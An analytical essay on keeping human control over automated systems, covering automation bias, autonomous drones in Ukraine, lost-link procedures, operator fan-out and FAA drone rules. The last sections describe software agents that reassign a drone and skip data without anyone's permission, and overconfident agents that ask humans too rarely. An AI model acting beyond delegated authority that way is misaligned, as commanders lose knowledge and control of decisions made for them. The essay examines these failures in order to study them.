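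Lack of time was only part of the failure. The crew had over four minutes and could have recovered if they had recognised the stall early. But the autopilot returned control without warning, at night, just as the pilots lost the readings they normally used to fly by hand.

### Trust in an optionally piloted aircraft

Air France 447 was cruising when the trouble began, and pilots seem most willing to relax during cruise. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 200 hours of tests in Canada between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft, a light two-seater, could taxi, take off, fly a route and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a pilot supervising from the ground.

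Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own flights and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system and how much trust the situation had required. In the researchers' model, a person takes over when the situation requires more trust than they have in the system.

The required level rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the automation, and was highest during landing. In the cruise, the system held its course more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, so the pilot slowly came to trust it and moved their hand away from the switch. While taxiing, pilots sometimes took over just because the system drove too gently. Since pilots didn't intervene only for safety, a count of takeovers would be a poor measure of how often the system failed.

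The ratings are weak evidence for the model. The participants gave them after the fact, partly by looking at when they had disengaged the autopilot, so low trust was likely to coincide with takeovers. Five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. Their paper covers normal flights, so we can't tell from it whether a relaxed pilot would have reacted in time to a failure.

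### Approving thousands of targets in Ukraine

A supervisor can also run out of time because there are too many decisions, even if none is very urgent. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, Ukraine's Avengers software can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. People still check the targets and decide which to attack, and Ukrainian officials say the software is meant to filter information for human judgement. But the piece raises the question of when tired analysts will start to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer properly assess.

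A rough calculation shows when this would happen. If a proper check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours. That is a week's work for 17 people who each work 60 hours. If only five people are available, they have 90 seconds for each target. The five minutes is an invented figure, and the real workload could be much lower because Ukraine lacks the munitions to attack everything the software finds. (Soldiers who supervise several drones at once face a similar shortage of attention.)

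The piece nevertheless calls Ukraine empirical evidence that human oversight is giving way. Its account of Avengers doesn't support such a strong claim, because it quotes nobody who approves the targets and doesn't say how many people do this or how long they take. It offers informed opinion about a risk, but no eyewitness testimony that approval has become nominal.

It also says that observers have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If so, the reviewers weren't necessarily careless, and more careful review wouldn't have changed the threshold their commanders had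 set.

Ukraine no longer requires, for some tasks, that a person approve each attack. Its Octopus interceptor, for example, can attack incoming drones without such approval. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set in advance. That is plausible for defence against drones, but it doesn't justify hasty approval of ground targets, which reviewers often have longer to assess.

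### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

There is reasonable evidence that practice helps, though much of it comes from comparing people who already differed in experience. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues divided 60 people from a university into three groups for a simulated reconnaissance mission with a computer-controlled aircraft. One group read a six-page description of how the aircraft made decisions, another had a practice round with it, and the third did neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people develop good team strategies sooner. Those who read the description did so fastest but became too cautious to score highly, while those who practised experimented more but felt they understood less well how the aircraft worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the two, but their study didn't test sudden takeovers.

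According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills. This follows Bainbridge's advice to let operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, if that is impractical, to give them simulator training.

Simply warning people that an AI makes mistakes appears to help less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which volunteers judged whether samples held more dark or light cells, while a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Volunteers who had been warned got 32% of those samples wrong, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those working without the AI. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without, so the warning may have done more to stop people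 from learning to repeat the AI's mistake than to stop them from following its wrong advice.

**Forced delay.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. But Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the cadets also had to answer first, and some still switched to wrong answers. Deciding first also takes time, so it suits an analyst reviewing a target that will still be there tomorrow, but not a pilot responding to a stall warning. A compulsory pause after the advice appears is a different measure, and this research doesn't show that it works.

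**Displays of uncertainty.** Telling people how reliable an adviser is can change what they do. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, but the civilians in the comparison hardly distinguished between the two. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment couldn't show that the information improved decisions. The description was also about the adviser in general, whereas a live display would show how uncertain the machine was about a particular aircraft.

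According to *Trusting the Tool*, explaining the machine's advice can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. That would help when the robot detects that it is stuck, but not when it has chosen the wrong tunnel with high confidence.

*Trusting the Tool* also notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system. This is a reason to remove false alarms, but it doesn't show how many true alarms a person can handle. Bainbridge thought that operators needed alarms to notice rare events, but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them.

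In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues say it is unclear whether the changes worked. The US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

There is more direct evidence for making the machine easier to correct than for changing the number of alerts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that accepts a target with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore encourage rubber-stamping.

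Bainbridge didn't expect any operator to have time to work out what to do when a failure develops within seconds. She wrote that the machine should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so its crew may have to rely on responses practised until they need little thought. Where even those would be too slow, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

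## What should a machine do when it loses contact with its commander?

A machine needs an automatic response for when its control link fails, because even an alert supervisor can't get an order through. Designers and commanders have to choose that response beforehand from five main options, each of which assumes something about the machine's surroundings.

| Response | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
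|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine can safely stay where it is | A vehicle halts across a fire exit |
| Hold position, by hovering or circling | The space stays clear and the link returns before the fuel runs out | The fault lasts for hours |
| Return | The way back and the landing place are safe | An enemy follows a drone to its operator |
| Continue within the last order | What the commander knew still holds | Friendly troops have moved into the target area |
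| Decide afresh | The machine can tell what has changed and what matters | The camera's software misreads the scene |

Making new decisions after losing contact is the most demanding option for the software. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings showed how a few pieces of tape made a computer-vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Computer vision has improved since then, so that trick may no longer work. But she also argued that people must be in the loop where uncertainty is likely, and a lost link removes them even when the situation is highly uncertain.

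### A civil drone's lost-link procedure

Large civil drones usually combine holding with returning. Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline at 60 m/s, with its pilot in a control station 100 km away. The drone and the station exchange messages many times a second, and each has a computer that detects when valid messages stop arriving. Sometimes only the link from the station to the drone fails, so the pilot can still see the drone's position but can't change its course.

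Most interruptions last only a moment, so the drone's computer starts a timer and keeps the drone on course. With a ten-second timer, the drone covers 600 m before it reacts. A shorter timer would reduce that distance, but the drone would leave its course more often for interruptions that were about to end.

When the timer runs out, the drone follows a route the pilot loaded before take-off. It might climb, which often restores a link blocked by a hill, then fly to a quiet area and circle there for 20 minutes. If contact hasn't returned by then, it flies home and lands, or comes down at a chosen site where nobody lives. The pilot has to update this route during the flight, because a straight line home may be safe from one end of the pipeline but cross a mountain from the other.

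Air traffic control needs to know at once when a drone loses contact with its pilot. In the United States, the drone's transponder can switch to code 7400, which marks a lost link on the controller's screen. The pilot also calls the controller to say where the drone will turn, how high it will fly and how long it will circle. The controller can't redirect the drone, so he or she moves other aircraft out of its way.

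This works only if the drone flies the route the pilot described. A drone that worked out a better route would make the controller's job harder, which is a good reason not to let civil drones choose new routes in shared airspace.

### Nogales, 25 April 2006

A Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Arizona border when the pilot's console froze. The pilot transferred control to the console beside it, which the camera operator had been using. The camera operator's lever for adjusting the camera's iris became the engine control after the transfer. It was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot hadn't followed the checklist, which included matching the levers on the two consoles before transferring control.

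The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't realise that its engine had stopped. He switched off the ground transmitter, expecting the lost-link procedure to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route, but it couldn't climb without engine power. To save the battery, the aircraft's computer turned off other equipment, including the transponder and a satellite link. The aircraft then sank too low for the ground antenna to reach it and crashed near Nogales, injuring nobody.

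The US National Transportation Safety Board named as probable causes the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. It also criticised the repeated, unresolved console failures and the agency's oversight of the programme. The lost-link procedure assumed that the aircraft could still fly, so it failed because of the same fault that had led the pilot to use it. Controllers could also no longer see the aircraft's altitude because the transponder was off.

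A lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and should have flown back to its base. Instead it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

### When a factory robot loses the network

Losing contact is an easier problem for a mobile robot in a factory, because the robot can usually stop without falling or hitting anyone. Its safety functions are on board, so it still stops for pedestrians when the wireless network is down.

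Under VDA 5050, a vehicle that loses contact drives to the end of its released route and waits there. Continuing with the last order is fairly safe here because the fleet software keeps other vehicles off that stretch.

The fleet software may be slow to detect a lost connection. The vehicle regularly sends a short "heartbeat" signal to a message server, which reports a lost connection after one and a half intervals without a signal. If the interval is 15 seconds, that takes 22.5 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s can travel 34 m. The software must therefore keep the vehicle's stretch of route reserved until the vehicle reconnects or somebody goes to check on it.

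If the signal from a portable wireless stop button disappears, the robot can't receive an order to stop from it, so engineers design the robot to stop once the signal has been missing for a short set time. This causes some unnecessary stops, which reduce production but seldom hurt anyone.

### Why jamming reverses the choice

In war, an enemy can deliberately cut contact. Stopping when the link fails protects people in a factory, but if an attack drone stopped or flew home, anyone with a strong enough radio jammer could protect a target from it. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, identifies this electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for moving navigation and target recognition on board the drone.

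A drone may lose contact just as it attacks, even if nobody is jamming it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that steep dives can break the satellite link of the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, because its antenna loses the satellite. He was speaking to Business Insider, whose interview is summarised in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

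As an alternative to autonomy, both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the operator can see and steer until impact, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees.

### Guidance in the final approach

Many Ukrainian drones instead use software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The operator flies the drone towards the front, chooses a target such as a lorry, and marks it on the video screen. The software stores what the marked patch looks like and searches for the closest match in each new camera image. If the match is to the right of the image's centre, the drone turns right.

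The correction can be a simple calculation. Suppose the camera sees 60° across an image 640 pixels wide, and the lorry appears 64 pixels right of centre:

64 × (60° ÷ 640) = 6°

The drone turns about 6° to the right, takes another image and repeats the calculation. The camera and computer are on board, so the drone can keep doing this if jamming cuts the video. It is carrying out a person's earlier decision about what to attack.

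However, the operator can no longer change the decision. If the software takes over when the drone is 900 m from the lorry and flying at 30 m/s, the drone needs another 30 seconds to reach it. In that time, a bus could pass in front of the lorry and the software could start following the bus.

Some systems need less from the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled close to them in lorries. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. In that case, people chose the air base and the type of aircraft, which is less specific than marking one aircraft on a screen.

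The percentage of a mission that is automated doesn't show who chose the target. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor system automates 95% of the interception. But Ukraine's defence ministry said the operator selects the target and orders the attack (Outlook India, 2026), so the remaining 5% includes the decision that matters most for command.

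### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

A more autonomous drone chooses its own target after a person sends it to an area. The New York Times reported on 24 August 2026 that a Russian drone did this in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. The drone, a cheap mass-produced model called the Molniya, was approaching a petrol station when it hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

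Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, summarizes the investigation and sets out the evidence in *NYT* (2026). People outside the Ukrainian investigation could check some of the findings more directly than others.

| Finding | What it rests on | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that hadn't exploded, and Nvidia identified them | Physical, with outside confirmation |
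| The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator | Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage | Physical, as Ukraine reports it |
| The drone flew in a group of about six, none sending radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials said so | Official statement |
| The software was trained to attack propane tanks, among other things | Ukrainian experts read unencrypted code and images in a recovered computer | Investigators' interpretation |
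| The fatal drone selected its own target | All of the above | Inference |

The missing antenna isn't enough to support the inference. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be flying a programmed route. The camera and stored terrain images could also have served only for navigation. The argument therefore depends mostly on the code, and on whether the recognition software was running during that flight.

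Russia hasn't publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target, according to Outlook India. The crash doesn't show whether it did, because the drone hit the wall before it reached any tank. The photographs don't show this either because, according to Meduza, the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

UNIAN's *Плохой знак* reports that, before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described another Molniya with only a camera and a computer. He said Ukraine had previously seen this arrangement only on a Russian drone known as the V2U. His account makes it more likely that Russia was testing such drones, but it comes from the same side in the war.

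The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar calling this the first documented case of its kind. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed, which fits the evidence better. Russia was probably testing drones that could choose targets, and it is plausible that one of them killed these people.

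Even if the inference is correct, the machine made only the last choice, after people had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station beside an apartment building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear the apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Better target recognition wouldn't have prevented that, and a direct hit on a propane tank might have killed more people.

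Defenders can't jam the controls of a drone without a link, and it gives no radio signal to warn them. Beskrestnov cautioned that drone detectors no longer save people, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include about 240 miles of netting, as well as plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

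### The Ukrainian claim of June 2026

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian attack is much weaker. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, about a test two years earlier. He said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then searched for targets by themselves.

According to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), the drones had orders to fly 3 to 5 km and then switch to "terminator mode", in which software looked for people, vehicles and buildings to attack. The unit that launched them had no video and no way to call them back. Afterwards it sent human-piloted drones to look at the area. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

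He wasn't at the test, and no footage shows the drones attacking. The dead soldiers and wrecked lorry are weak evidence, because the area was heavily contested and artillery or other drones could have hit them. Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries didn't answer questions about the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially bans AI from the final stage of an attack, so the government has a reason to stay silent whether or not the claim is true.

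Tom's Hardware's article on Zaporizhzhia also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers autonomously in 2024. The sentence is about an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, but doesn't make clear whether he confirmed those deaths. If he did, the claim would have a second, better-placed source.

This would not necessarily be the first such attack. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) describes a UN panel's report on drones in Libya that could attack without a data connection to an operator. It is unclear from the report whether the drones killed anyone.

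Small Wars Journal argues that weapons without a communications link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Kokhanovskyy's account fits this argument better than the Zaporizhzhia case does, because much of the evidence in Zaporizhzhia came from onboard computers. Investigators may be able to learn from those computers which targets a drone could recognise, but they could learn why it attacked a particular one only if it also recorded its camera images and decisions in a form that survived the explosion.

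### Limits that outlast the link

A commander can set limits on a weapon before losing contact with it. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, calls for clear limits on where and when weapons that adapt in use may operate, and for reliable ways to deactivate them. Limits on place and time can still work after the link is lost, when a remote order to deactivate would not reach the weapon.

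**Recall.** A commander can still recall a machine that has lost contact if it was instructed beforehand to treat silence as an order to turn back. During the Cold War, US bombers could fly towards the Soviet Union and turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A drone could follow the same rule and attack only if it receives new permission at the edge of the target area.

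If a weapon had to stop its attack whenever it lost contact, jamming would stop the attack, so armies are unlikely to use this rule for every weapon. The rule makes the most sense for a drone that will search an area where civilians may be, because its commander knows least about what it will hit. A commander could more reasonably let a drone aimed at a runway continue after losing contact.

**Time limits.** A clock on the weapon needs no link. It also limits the area in which the weapon can do harm, because a drone can't go further than its speed multiplied by the time left:

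largest possible area = π × (speed × time)²

At 30 m/s, a drone with ten minutes left can reach any point within 18 km, an area of about 1,020 km². Halving the time to five minutes halves the range to 9 km and cuts the area to a quarter, about 250 km².

The time limit should also depend on how quickly the commander's information goes out of date. If the nearest civilian traffic is 3 km from the target area and moves at 15 m/s, it could arrive 200 seconds after the commander last checked. A 180-second timer would disarm the drone before then, provided that it starts at the last check and not at launch.

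**Geographic limits.** A drone can stay inside a programmed boundary only if it can determine its position, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link. If its position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it could be off by 200 m after 10 km, so the programmed boundary should be at least 200 m inside the real one. Comparing camera images with stored maps can correct the drift, though less reliably over snow or open water.

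An expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 km by itself could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before any autonomous search began. This also gives the operator a late chance to check the area.

When a limit takes effect, the weapon needs a safe way to end its flight, because even a drone with a disarmed warhead has to come down somewhere. In July 2019 a 95 kg prototype drone at Goodwood in southern England stopped responding to its pilot, and its emergency cut-off didn't work. British investigators found that it climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights arriving at Gatwick. Only its battery still limited the flight, and when that ran out, the drone fell about 40 m from occupied houses.

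The US directive on autonomous weapons already requires limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and some proposed treaty rules would make similar limits binding. These limits restrict a machine only as much as the commander intends. The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account had a rough geographic limit because they began searching only after flying a set distance, but within the search area their software could attack anything it recognised as a person, vehicle or building.

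## How can one person command many machines?

The ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's account took up none of their unit's attention after they flew off, but only because nobody could contact them. When people can still correct their machines, each correction takes time. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise effectively, and they have a simple formula for it.

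### Seven drones, or four

Suppose a camera drone needs 10 seconds of its operator's time to get a new route, then flies usefully for 60 seconds before it needs another. The 60 seconds are its neglect time, the time for which the operator can leave it alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. The 10 seconds are the interaction time. While the drone flies by itself, the operator can attend to six others for 10 seconds each, which makes seven in all:

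fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, trace the formula to earlier work on ground robots and list its assumptions. Machines need help one at a time and get it at once, and the operator is never idle while a machine needs attention. These assumptions can't hold in practice, so Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting:

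fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, the result is 60 ÷ (10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

A drone may wait because the operator hasn't noticed its problem or is busy with another drone. The revised formula adds both kinds of delay. It probably gives too much weight to waits for a busy operator, because it already counts the operator's work on the other drone. The formula suits unnoticed problems better, because the operator's time is then lost.

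Seven drones would be too many even without waiting, because they would keep the operator busy for all 70 seconds of each cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Five drones would take 50 of the 70 seconds, or 71%, so the practical limit in this example is four or five.

### What operators managed in a simulator

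Cummings and Mitchell gave each of 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, four simulated drones and a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plan when targets or threats changed. Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software, with three people per version, in two half-hour sessions, one easier and one harder.

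Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the simulation. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because nobody had noticed the problem, and 35 seconds in a queue. Once a participant had selected the drone, solving the problem took an average of 82 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so a planner couldn't use these figures for a real mission.

Including the delays cut the predicted number of machines one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. That would reduce a prediction of seven drones to between two and four. The smallest cut, 36%, was for the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

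Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they stopped noticing drones in trouble. In the harder session, they did not effectively control even four drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the software is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to test such aids before relying on them.

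Fan-out also depends on how long the operator thinks a machine can work alone, which *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from how long it actually can. If a nervous operator checks the drone in the example every 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3. An operator who trusts it for 120 seconds could take on 13 drones, but each would spend half its unattended time performing badly. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle.

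### Giving orders to a group

The formula uses averages, but a storm can reach twenty survey drones at once. If each needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or nine and a half minutes. An operator who can use one command to order all twenty to land at the nearest approved site needs only a few seconds.

Group orders also help with ordinary work. An operator searching a bay with six drones could steer each one, or draw six routes, or give the group a single order with a goal, an area and some limits: search the bay by 15:00, stay below 100 m, don't cross the harbour boundary, and report any boat. Software then divides the bay into strips and assigns them. If one drone's battery runs low, the software gives the rest of its strip to its neighbours, and the operator may not need to do anything. (Factory fleet software assigns deliveries in much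 the same way.)

This works only if the operator lets the software run without interfering. Nehme and Cummings describe operators who insist on drawing a path by hand when an automatic planner is available, which reduces fan-out even though the machines haven't changed. They also describe a simpler kind of grouping, in which the operator mentally groups the machines, for example by treating the coastal drones and the inland drones as two units.

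Giving orders to a whole group saves the operator from instructing each machine, but the operator still has to handle the problems that machines can't solve themselves. Suppose each drone has one such problem an hour, and each problem takes two minutes. Thirty drones would fill the operator's hour, and keeping the operator at most 70% busy would limit the group to 21. To raise that limit, engineers have to make the problems rarer or quicker to solve. A better map display would raise it only if it did one of those things.

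The most encouraging evidence comes from a November 2021 trial for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person at a time commanded a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Body sensors indicated that the commanders were often overloaded, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed the missions. They chose from tactics that the team had prepared, so the trial shows that one person can direct a large swarm through a familiar kind of task. It is weaker evidence of how many surprises that person could handle.

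A mistake in a group order also affects the whole group. If the operator enters the wrong harbour boundary, all six drones cross the real one.

### Who should command a fighter's drones?

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fight alongside crewed fighters. Their commander could be a pilot in one of those fighters or the staff of a command centre. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, written in 2024 when the Air Force planned to build more than 1,000 of the aircraft, compares the two arrangements. They differ roughly as follows:

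| | Pilot in a nearby fighter | Command centre |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The pilot is also flying and fighting | Staff can share the work, but have many missions to follow |
| Delay | Short: the pilot can see the change and give the order | Longer: reports and orders pass through more links and people |
| Vulnerability | If the fighter is shot down, the drones lose their commander; its radio signals may reveal its position | The staff are far from the fighting, but an enemy can attack the building or jam the long-distance link |

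CSIS concludes that the choice should depend on the mission. A pilot in a dogfight needs drones that respond at once. A command centre sees more of the battle and can better concentrate aircraft where they matter most. In one CSIS example, F-35 fighters and their drones are hunting enemy aircraft when the command centre learns that other enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre sends the drones to protect it, and the F-35s continue at greater risk.

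Transferring command of the drones from a pilot to the centre could be dangerous, because the pilot may already have flown towards the enemy expecting the drones to go ahead as decoys. An air force could adopt the factories' single point of control, so that only one person directs a drone at a time. The pilot would need to know immediately when the drones had a new commander. Somebody would also have to decide before take-off whether the centre may take command without the pilot's agreement.

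The case for commanding drones from the cockpit is weakest on workload. CSIS suggests that ten fighters flying with 100 drones would be more effective than smaller teams. That is ten drones per pilot, while the participants in the simulator struggled with four and had no aircraft of their own to fly. Pilots could manage ten only if they gave orders to the drones as a group and rarely had to correct them. CSIS calls for war games and experiments on command arrangements, and warns that drones that can't do enough on their own would overwhelm pilots with information.

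Both competing designs are now flying, General Atomics' YFQ-42A since August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A since October 2025. The companies have also demonstrated both ways of giving orders. In October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit, and in February 2026 an operator on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. Each demonstration involved one drone and no enemy, so neither provides much evidence about the operator's workload or the effects of jamming.

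### A delivery company's drones

Civil drone companies also face the question of how many machines one person can command. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly where neither the pilot nor a chain of observers can see them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025.

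The rule isn't final. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The final text wasn't public when the FAA submitted it, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The FAA was still approving flights individually in November, when it authorised a drone to fly from the Louisiana coast to an oil platform (RTTNews, *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America*, 2026).

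The rules described below are from the 2025 proposal, and the final rule may change them. The proposal would divide the work that a pilot in command would otherwise do among a company, its staff and software.

| Who or what | Part in the flight |
|---|---|
| The company | Has primary responsibility for safety and for obeying the rules |
| Operations supervisor | Oversees all the company's flights, and makes sure staff are trained |
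| Flight coordinator | Watches the flights and intervenes if necessary |
| Software on the drone | Detects and avoids other aircraft that broadcast their position |
| Automated data service | Can help to keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft |

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the agency's description of the operations supervisor as the "final authority" for the safe operation of all the company's drones. Aviation law uses the same phrase for a captain, who is on board only one aircraft. A supervisor with dozens of drones in the air can set limits and cancel flights, but could hardly intervene when one was about to hit something, so the coordinator or the software would have to. Because the supervisor exercises authority mostly in advance,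 it would be fair to blame the supervisor for a bad procedure but not for missing a two-second warning.

The FAA's proposal limits how many drones a company may have active under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the limits as 100 for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for farming. A company that wants more needs an operating certificate, which brings closer oversight and requires a formal system for managing safety.

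These limits apply to companies and don't set how many drones each coordinator can watch. A company with 100 drones in the air could have 25 coordinators watching four each, or five watching 20 each. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. That is sensible, since a drone that avoids other aircraft by itself can have a much longer neglect time than one that doesn't. But the FAA should ask what happens when a storm or a failed data service affects all of a coordinator's drones together, which an average workload wouldn't show.

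The proposal's right-of-way rules are its most disputed part. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. In some areas away from airports, however, a crewed aircraft without broadcasting equipment would have to yield to the drone. Its pilot would be responsible for avoiding the drone, even though drones are small and hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. Ryan notes that congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

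### When software passes on the orders

A commander could reduce the workload further by letting software agents write the group orders. Suppose an officer instructs an agent to find missile launchers north of a river and suggest what to do about them. The agent selects drone video to search and skips the radar images. It passes the video to a second agent, which detects a blurred shape and sends a request to a third. The third agent diverts a drone from watching a bridge to take a closer look at the shape.

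The officer asked only for information and options, but the agents chose between video and radar and left the bridge unwatched without anyone's permission. The officer will choose among options that depend on those decisions, and may never learn that radar images of the area existed. Richard and colleagues observe that fielding such agents changes who decides what and who knows what, even if job titles stay the same.

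*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, with agents in general, people usually state the result they want much more clearly than the authority they are handing over. Linking agents together doesn't settle who is responsible for each part of the task, or what should happen when one can't do its part. The paper recommends that the software record responsibilities and unfinished commitments as it works. In the example, this record would show that the drone was assigned to the bridge and that moving it required somebody's consent.

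### When should an agent ask?

Asking for consent at every step would bring back the workload that the agents were supposed to remove. According to Mirsky and colleagues, an agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. Older research on sharing control offers rules for this that compare the benefit of a better decision with the cost of delay. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if:

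(human's chance of being right − agent's chance) × cost of a mistake > cost of waiting

In an invented example, an agent judges correctly 80% of the time whether a blurred shape is a launcher, and an officer does so 95% of the time. If a mistake loses 100 points, asking the officer gains an average of (0.95 − 0.80) × 100 = 15 points before counting the delay. If each minute of delay loses 2 points, the agent should ask when it expects an answer within seven and a half minutes. Nobody in a real headquarters would know these numbers so precisely.

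The rule depends on how well the agent estimates its own accuracy. If the same agent estimates that it is right 94% of the time, asking appears to be worth only 1 point, so it will ask only if the expected wait for an answer is no more than 30 seconds. Overconfident agents therefore ask too rarely.

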